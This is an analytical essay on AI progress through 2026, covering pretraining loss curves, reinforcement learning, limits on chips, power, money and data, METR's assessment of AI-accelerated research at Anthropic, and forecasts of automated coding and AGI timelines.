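Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models became much more capable with almost no improvement in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning was still a small part of the total and scaling it up brought very large gains.

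A small part of the training budget can grow very fast, but only for a while. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute. Increasing it fiftyfold would raise total training compute by only about half, but another fiftyfold increase would multiply the total by about 17. Once reinforcement learning is a large share of training, it can't grow much faster than training compute as a whole.

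The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 may have been a temporary boost. The blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's only in late 2025 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). If the same technique sped up each company's progress once, that would explain the pattern without continuing acceleration. This is a good argument against counting two accelerations in the record, but it doesn't establish when the faster rate will end.

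Models also began to do much more computing per question at about the same time, and Epoch AI cautions that the effects of this change are hard to separate from those of heavier reinforcement learning. If the extra computing were the main cause, the gains would be unlikely to continue for a decade, since a model that needs ever more computing for each task eventually costs more than the person it replaces. One can check this by comparing the growth in the cost of completing METR's tasks with the growth in their length. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* concludes that unsustainable increases in computing per task probably don't explain most of the recent gains.

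### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Companies used to keep their pretraining losses secret because competitors can learn from them. OpenAI published its record of losses on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December, as part of a debate about using loss to pace AI development.

OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, held out from training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose. If the figures are natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's explanation, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 gave it 47%.

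Progress was very uneven. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 with little improvement in loss, but the loss began to drop quickly with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) at METR fitted two straight lines to the loss over time. It fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times faster. Under a scaling law, the decline should have slowed instead, because steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

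Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate and in roughly three years at the old one. Expectations for 2027 therefore depend heavily on why the rate changed.

The least dramatic explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2, and outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months. That would have given OpenAI enough time to fix the earlier problems, add the accumulated improvements and use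 chips it had previously been unable to use well. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default hypothesis.

On this account, the steep line and the flat one before it are each misleading on their own. The value fell from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, a drop of 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year. That is twice the rate of the flat line and about a quarter of the rate of the steep one.

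The measurement may also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the drop, but reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the correction would make the flat years look better without affecting the drop in 2026. A shift in training data seems to me a more serious possibility. If OpenAI trained its models on a larger share of code, they would get better at predicting code without improving as much at everything else.

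Anthropic's loss curve is a partial check on OpenAI's. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the last of them has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2. A steep drop at a second company, on different data, makes a fluke in OpenAI's sample less likely, and OpenAI's failed scale-ups can't explain it. But the drop comes from a single model, and neither company has published the version of its graph that Raschka asked for, with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the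 improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods, including any that AI systems helped to find.

### Chips, electricity, money and data

Training compute can't keep growing fourfold a year for ten years. A rough estimate of when that growth would have to stop starts with a run of 10^26 operations in 2026 and extends the trend from there. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit, sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of cooling and other equipment, and rents for around $2 an hour. The estimate assumes that each year chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt and per dollar as the year before, and that each run takes three months.

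| Year | Operations | Chips, in H100 equivalents | Power | Cost of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 0.04 GW | $0.14 billion |
| 2030 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 8 million | 3 GW | $9 billion |
| 2032 | 4 × 10^29 | 130 million | 24 GW | $75 billion |
| 2036 | 10^32 | 33 billion | 1,600 GW | $5 trillion |

The last row is absurd because a single training run would use nearly half the output of all the world's power stations. The 2030 run would be expensive but looks possible, so on these assumptions growth has to slow somewhere in the early 2030s. If the starting run were ten times larger, we would reach every row about 20 months earlier.

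*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) is still the most detailed projection of chip supply. It estimates that manufacturers could supply about 100 million H100 equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) for one training run by 2030. Eight million is well below 100 million, and 130 million is not far above it. The total supply of chips is therefore more likely to limit training runs after 2030 than before, although shortages of memory and chip-packaging capacity already delay individual projects.

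Sevilla and colleagues expected that a single site could get between 1 and 5 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, a range that includes the 3 gigawatts in the table. By 2032 a developer would have to spread one run across many sites. In its *World Energy Outlook* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. The run in the 2030 row would use less than 1% of that 2030 total. The agency is more immediately worried about the wait for grid connections and power equipment, because of which some planned sites will open late or not at all. Bengio and colleagues also name energy and data as bottlenecks that could slow AI before 2030.

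Money could run short sooner than either, because it depends on investors' confidence. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026). One run would cost little by comparison, even in the 2032 row, but the companies also need chips for experiments and for serving users. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. An index of chip stocks then lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026.

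A fall in share prices makes new data centres harder to finance, though it doesn't cancel those already half built. Because sites take years to plan and build, a loss of investor confidence now would affect training runs around 2028 or 2029. Of the possible limits, financing is the only one that could take effect before 2030 without a physical shortage, and it is also the hardest to forecast.

Human-written text is the other early limit. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. The scaling law implies a similar limit. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per weight, close to the most efficient ratio. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would support a run of about 3 × 10^28 operations, the size in the 2030 row. Developers often use far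 more text per weight because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han put the excess at up to 100 times, and at that extreme a run of about 3 × 10^26 operations would use the whole stock. Some developers may already have reached that size.

Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress at once. With 300 trillion tokens, the penalty for finite text in the Hoffmann formula is only 0.04, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla, and developers can still enlarge the model. They can also repeat text, though dozens of repetitions work worse than fresh material, or have models write new text. Patel and Han did not test whether this synthetic text is an adequate substitute, though they say they have no particular reason to think it isn't. If it isn't, the main source of the efficiency gains they measured would stall. The shortage affects reinforcement learning less, because it depends more on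 problems with checkable answers than on prose.

Nobody can calculate a comparable ceiling for algorithmic efficiency, so most of the uncertainty about the 2030s is about efficiency. If training compute grows fourfold a year until 2030 and then stops, while efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year until 2036, effective compute would rise about 15 billion times. If compute instead stops growing today and efficiency improves at Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold a year, the gain would be about 550 times, roughly twice the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If better data also stops contributing and only model designs improve, the gain would be about ninefold.

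The high figure is too generous, because efficiency gains partly depend on larger runs and on chips for experiments. The ninefold figure is right only if funding starts to collapse immediately, synthetic data doesn't work and reinforcement learning brings no further gains. The fall in loss during 2026 is evidence against all three happening together. On present evidence, AI will therefore probably keep improving substantially until about 2030, barring a financial crash. After that, the pace depends mostly on how quickly researchers, human or artificial, can find better methods when the supply of chips no longer quadruples every year.

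## Will AI speed up AI research itself?

AI systems may take over a growing share of the search for better AI methods. Progress will depend mostly on that search once the supply of chips grows more slowly. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable, so each advance helps produce the next. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" was an extreme version of this that needed no human help.

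AI currently automates only part of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. OpenAI wants to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

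OpenAI's agents are better at some research tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they finish, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of the checks researchers make on training runs, but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, which means running finished models.

### The three stages of the loop

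In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, measured by both quality and quantity. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on how many chips are available for experiments. More effort then produces more capable AI.

Whether progress speeds up depends on how much each stage passes on to the next. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so that only algorithmic efficiency can improve, and define three numbers:

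- *a* is how many times research labour doubles when efficiency doubles once.
- *b* is how many times the rate of research effort doubles when labour doubles once.
- *c* is how many times efficiency doubles when the total effort spent so far doubles once.

The loop accelerates if

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

and fades if the product is below 1. To see why, suppose that total effort so far has just doubled. Efficiency has then doubled *c* times, labour *a* × *c* times and the rate of effort *a* × *b* × *c* times. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last one, so it arrives sooner only if the rate of effort has more than doubled. With a product of 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With a product of 0.8, each takes 15% longer.

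Diminishing returns affect *c*, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The shortage of chips affects *b*. Researchers have to test ideas about training by running experiments, so having ten times as many ideas helps little if the chips can test only a few of them. Economists often assume that output depends on the geometric mean of two equally important inputs. If labour and computing for experiments combine in this way, *b* is one half, and *a* × *c* has to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate. If chips are a tighter bottleneck than that, *b* falls towards zero as labour grows, and the loop fades however capable the AI becomes.

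A feedback loop that fades can still make AI progress much faster than it is now. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if progress didn't keep accelerating, and thinks society could not cope with that either.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on the strength of the loop comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the time horizons, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. It also saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark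 scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's own list in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could share its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

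METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

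METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous.

The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well.

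The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is correct, part of the apparent acceleration comes from starting scores that were too low.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI accounted for the rest of the increase. The guess is subjective, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

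So far, AI has contributed to AI research mostly by assisting human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs of such contributions.

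The finding was higher than several earlier estimates. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the effect of AI on the company's research at less than a factor of 2. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters mainly because Anthropic has tied a safety commitment to the factor of 2. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

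### How much faster are the researchers?

Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to improve models twice as fast without extra chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in two steps.

Better ideas raise only the efficiency part of effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute doubles about 4.6 times a year, with 2 doublings from training compute and about 2.6 from efficiency. Doubling that pace to 9.2 without faster growth in training compute would require 7.2 doublings a year from efficiency, or 2.8 times as many as before. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 times.

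The other step concerns experiments. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and only labour has sped up, then labour has to rise by the *square* of the gain in research output. Before rounding, the 2.8 is 2.77, and its square is about 7.7. The same arithmetic gives these results for other rates:

| Overall pace compared with before | Pace of efficiency gains | Speed-up needed in research labour |
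|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 (with all developers' models) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 (METR's estimate) | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 4.5 | 21 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 40 |

These numbers assume that extra labour caused the whole acceleration. Squaring also magnifies the uncertainty, so a range of 1.3 to 3 in overall pace becomes a range of about 2 to 21 in labour.

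Cotra raises the central figure to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. A tenfold speed-up is closer to giving each researcher ten days of working time per calendar day than to giving each one ten assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

Anthropic's staff say that their best internal model makes them about 12 times faster, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. The match is weak support because the 12 comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an Anthropic staff survey was not very informative because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. That month, METR (2026) also published its own survey, in which participants typically reported working three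 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and concise as the old, researchers' total output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and AI-written code may well be longer than necessary.

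Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing better AI that speeds up research again. Extrapolating this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans in nearly every field, within a year. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and the labour estimate behind it very uncertain, saying the figure could plausibly be substantially more or less than 10. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

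The extrapolation assumes that the loop will stay as strong, and there is only one doubling to judge from. By the table's arithmetic, going from twice the old pace to four times would take another fivefold increase in research labour, and more if new ideas get harder to find. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

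Davidson draws a more moderate conclusion from the same report. He now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed, and he expects full automation of AI research sooner. The evidence on experiments changed his views less. Progress has already doubled without faster growth in computing, which counts against economists who expected a chip shortage to immediately cancel the benefit of extra labour. The shortage could still do so later, which Davidson always found more plausible. He thinks sustained acceleration "could go either way".

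### Other explanations for the acceleration

Reinforcement learning could explain Anthropic's faster progress without any feedback loop. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's sped up only in late 2025, according to nostalgebraist, who suspects that METR measured the same gain arriving a year later at a different company. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. And if AI assistance had since doubled the industry's pace again, the frontier should now be advancing four times as fast as it did before the first doubling, but it is not.

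This argument fits METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers and its view that other factors mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's unreleased models stayed on the steeper line, which makes a one-time jump less likely but doesn't refute the argument, because reinforcement learning would also have produced a steeper line. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the *current* acceleration are among the redacted evidence, so outsiders may be unable to read the strongest reply to nostalgebraist. A slope that keeps rising through 2027 would favour the feedback loop, because compute for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than total training compute once it makes up a large share of that total.

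Even if nostalgebraist is right, the result still affects the loop. Davidson points out that anyone who doubts AI supplied the extra labour has to conclude that a given amount of research effort yields more capability than people thought, so *c* goes up in the formula instead of *a*.

Hiring is another possible explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's report. Two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. dprkay also redrew METR's graph and found that the data matched quite well with a jump when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

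Other companies' reports are mixed. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but the pace of a company's releases does not show how fast its best model improves. Kavukcuoglu's statement is also weaker evidence than a measurement of how much recursive self-improvement contributed.

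Sceptics can also point to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads as evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900% since July, and the amount of code changed per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if agents had doubled the pace of research at one company, they should have had a visible effect at the other.

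A shortage of chips would keep the number of experiments flat even as agents write the code faster, because the experiments would still wait in the same queue. OpenAI had warned in September that such bottlenecks would probably make the overall pace of progress lag behind its measures of activity. But a count doesn't capture whether experiments have become larger or better chosen, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast during 2026. The flat count is therefore better evidence that chips are limiting experiments than that research has failed to speed up.

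### When could AI replace a company's programmers?

Programming is the part of AI research that AI has changed most, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a simple model of when AI could take it over. The group's term for that point is the automated coder: AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, predict its arrival from three numbers:

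- *U*, how many times faster AI makes programmers today
- *d*, how many months the excess over 1 takes to double
- *T*, the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder

The model tracks the excess because a speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If the excess doubles every *d* months, the waiting time in months is

*d* × log₂[(*T* − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates are *U* = 2, *d* = 5 and *T* = 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings (2^4.25 ≈ 19). At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

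All three inputs rest on thin evidence. A METR study found that AI currently speeds up work by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff survey from April gave an average of 4. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research reasoned that if AI sped up all their work fourfold, Anthropic would not mind giving it up in return for every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

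The doubling time comes mainly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of 1.25 and, seven months later, one of 4. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen it to about 3.5 months because the model behind the later answers was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo chose 5 partly in deference to more cautious colleagues. If employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, the doubling time comes out about right, but if their exaggeration grows, it comes out too short. The 20 is reduced from the 32 in the group's full model, which assumes that AI is as efficient at programming as people are.

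Changing one number at a time, and then several together, moves the date as follows:

| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None (2, 5 months, 20) | 21 | May 2028 |
| AI speeds up programmers 1.04 times today | 44 | April 2030 |
| AI speeds up programmers 1.2 times today | 33 | May 2029 |
| AI speeds up programmers 4 times today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Excess doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
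| Excess doubles every 10 months | 42 | February 2030 |
| 10-fold speed-up is enough | 16 | December 2027 |
| 32-fold speed-up needed | 25 | September 2028 |
| 100-fold speed-up needed | 33 | May 2029 |
| Fast case: 4 times today, 3.5 months, 20-fold | 9 | May 2027 |
| Slow case: 1.2 times today, 10 months, 32-fold | 73 | September 2032 |

The required speed-up matters least of the three, though it sounds the most speculative. Doubling it lengthens the wait by only about one doubling time, or five months. The doubling time matters far more because the whole wait is proportional to it. The present speed-up matters most if it is near 1, since going from 1.04 to 2 takes almost five doublings of the excess over 1, more than the remaining growth takes.

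A constant doubling time is an assumption. Lifland and colleagues expect it to shorten somewhat as AI improves. It could also lengthen if agents master the tasks that are easy to check but then stop improving on the complex systems where OpenAI's agents still fail three times out of four.

The claims from inside Anthropic are now specific enough to test. The emoji polls suggested that AI made staff's work in general 12 times faster in October 2026. If the same was true of programming, the excess over normal speed was 11, which needs less than one more doubling to reach 19, a 20-fold speed-up. The model then predicts an automated coder in February 2027. If Anthropic still clearly needs its engineers by the summer of 2027, either the polls were far too high or a 20-fold speed-up is not enough to replace them.

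An automated coder would do only part of the work of AI research. People would still choose which questions to study, and experiments would still need chips. But most of the dates in the table fall before the early 2030s, when growth in training compute will probably have to slow. If those dates are right, AI will take over much of the programming while companies are still adding chips quickly, and the shortage of computing for experiments will slow the feedback loop less in its first years than it would a decade from now.

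## What do forecasters expect by the mid-2030s, and how accurate have they been?

According to the AI Futures Project's simple model, AI will take over a leading company's programming between 2027 and 2032. A large panel of experts was asked when AI will outdo professionals in every desk job, and the typical answer was 2050. The two questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a twenty-year gap, so at least one group is likely to be badly wrong.

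### The main forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. In 2022 the median researcher saw an even chance of this by 2060, and a year later by 2047, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's staff directed, checked and revised it.)

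The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, from April and May 2026. The institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. LEAP defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

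The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Those dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall chances are lower. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% by the late 2050s. The typical LEAP expert therefore puts the chance of AGI by the mid-2030s at somewhat less than 20%.

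Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In 2020 their median forecast was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. However, Sarma and colleagues note that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the earliest dates. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues published separate forecasts for the automated coder, with medians of November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their uncertainty differs even more, with 90th-percentile dates of April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

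Three months later the group moved its forecasts earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

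Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such an unexpected result could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. METR estimated a total speed-up of 1.4 for all developers, compared with 2 for Anthropic. If AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution across all developers is only about 1.3. Both estimates are uncertain, and most of the evidence behind them is redacted, but the group acted on the higher one.

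| Respondents | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI, by the site's lower standard | Median about 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by LEAP's definition | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
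| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, by LEAP's definition | About 40% by 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts no dates, but describes four scenarios for 2030 that range from a stall to an acceleration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) reports that foreign policy experts asked about 2035 disagreed on almost everything except that governments are failing to keep pace.

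### Why the answers run from 2027 to 2050

Some of the gap exists because the forecasts use different milestones. An automated coder has to replace programmers at one company, which may use it privately. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and beat strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, so falling short in a single occupation would delay it.

The cost conditions differ too. LEAP's is generous, since an AI that did $100 worth of legal work could cost up to $500. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares named forecasters. Its definition requires AI to be cheaper than people as well as faster and better, but only for most cognitive work, not all of it. Because a definition can be stricter in one way and looser in another, no simple correction converts one date into the other.

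Forecasters may also be predicting different stages of AI's development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability from its widespread use and from its measurable effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades to appear. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

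Different definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. The AI Futures Project's last milestone, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, requires more skill than LEAP's 90th-percentile standard. Yet the group gives it a 35% to 65% chance by the end of 2027, while LEAP's experts give their easier standard about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree could explain a delay of a few years, but hardly one of decades.

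The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. AI Impacts also asked researchers about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for machines doing every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, but many researchers evidently didn't reason that way. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can also move the date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues.

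The analyst then has to combine the answers. In AI Impacts' surveys, each respondent pairs three years with three probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analyst must fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and that both steps call for judgement. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 95%, 10% and 5%. The average is 37%, but the middle answer is 10%. Both figures accurately summarise the same opinions, but they would give a policymaker very different impressions.

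Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to extrapolate a trend. LEAP also asked about METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's long-run rate. But the median expert didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, which implies a slowdown to one doubling about every two and a half years.

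METR's results up to then showed no such slowdown. While the survey was still open, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that figure doubled every seven months, models would reach 8 hours by early 2027. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028 and members of the public in 2037. Some respondents may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks reliably, but most seem to have expected the trend to slow almost immediately. The AI Futures Project expects it to continue or speed up, and that disagreement probably explains more of the gap between the forecasts than any difference in definitions does.

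The groups also differ in whether their forecasts account for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Since August, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates would not apply if there were such a slowdown. LEAP asked its experts what they expect to happen, including any slowdown.

The exact date of AGI may also get more attention than it deserves. LEAP's experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will be as important as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above their roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so many of them evidently think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

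### LEAP's scenarios for 2030

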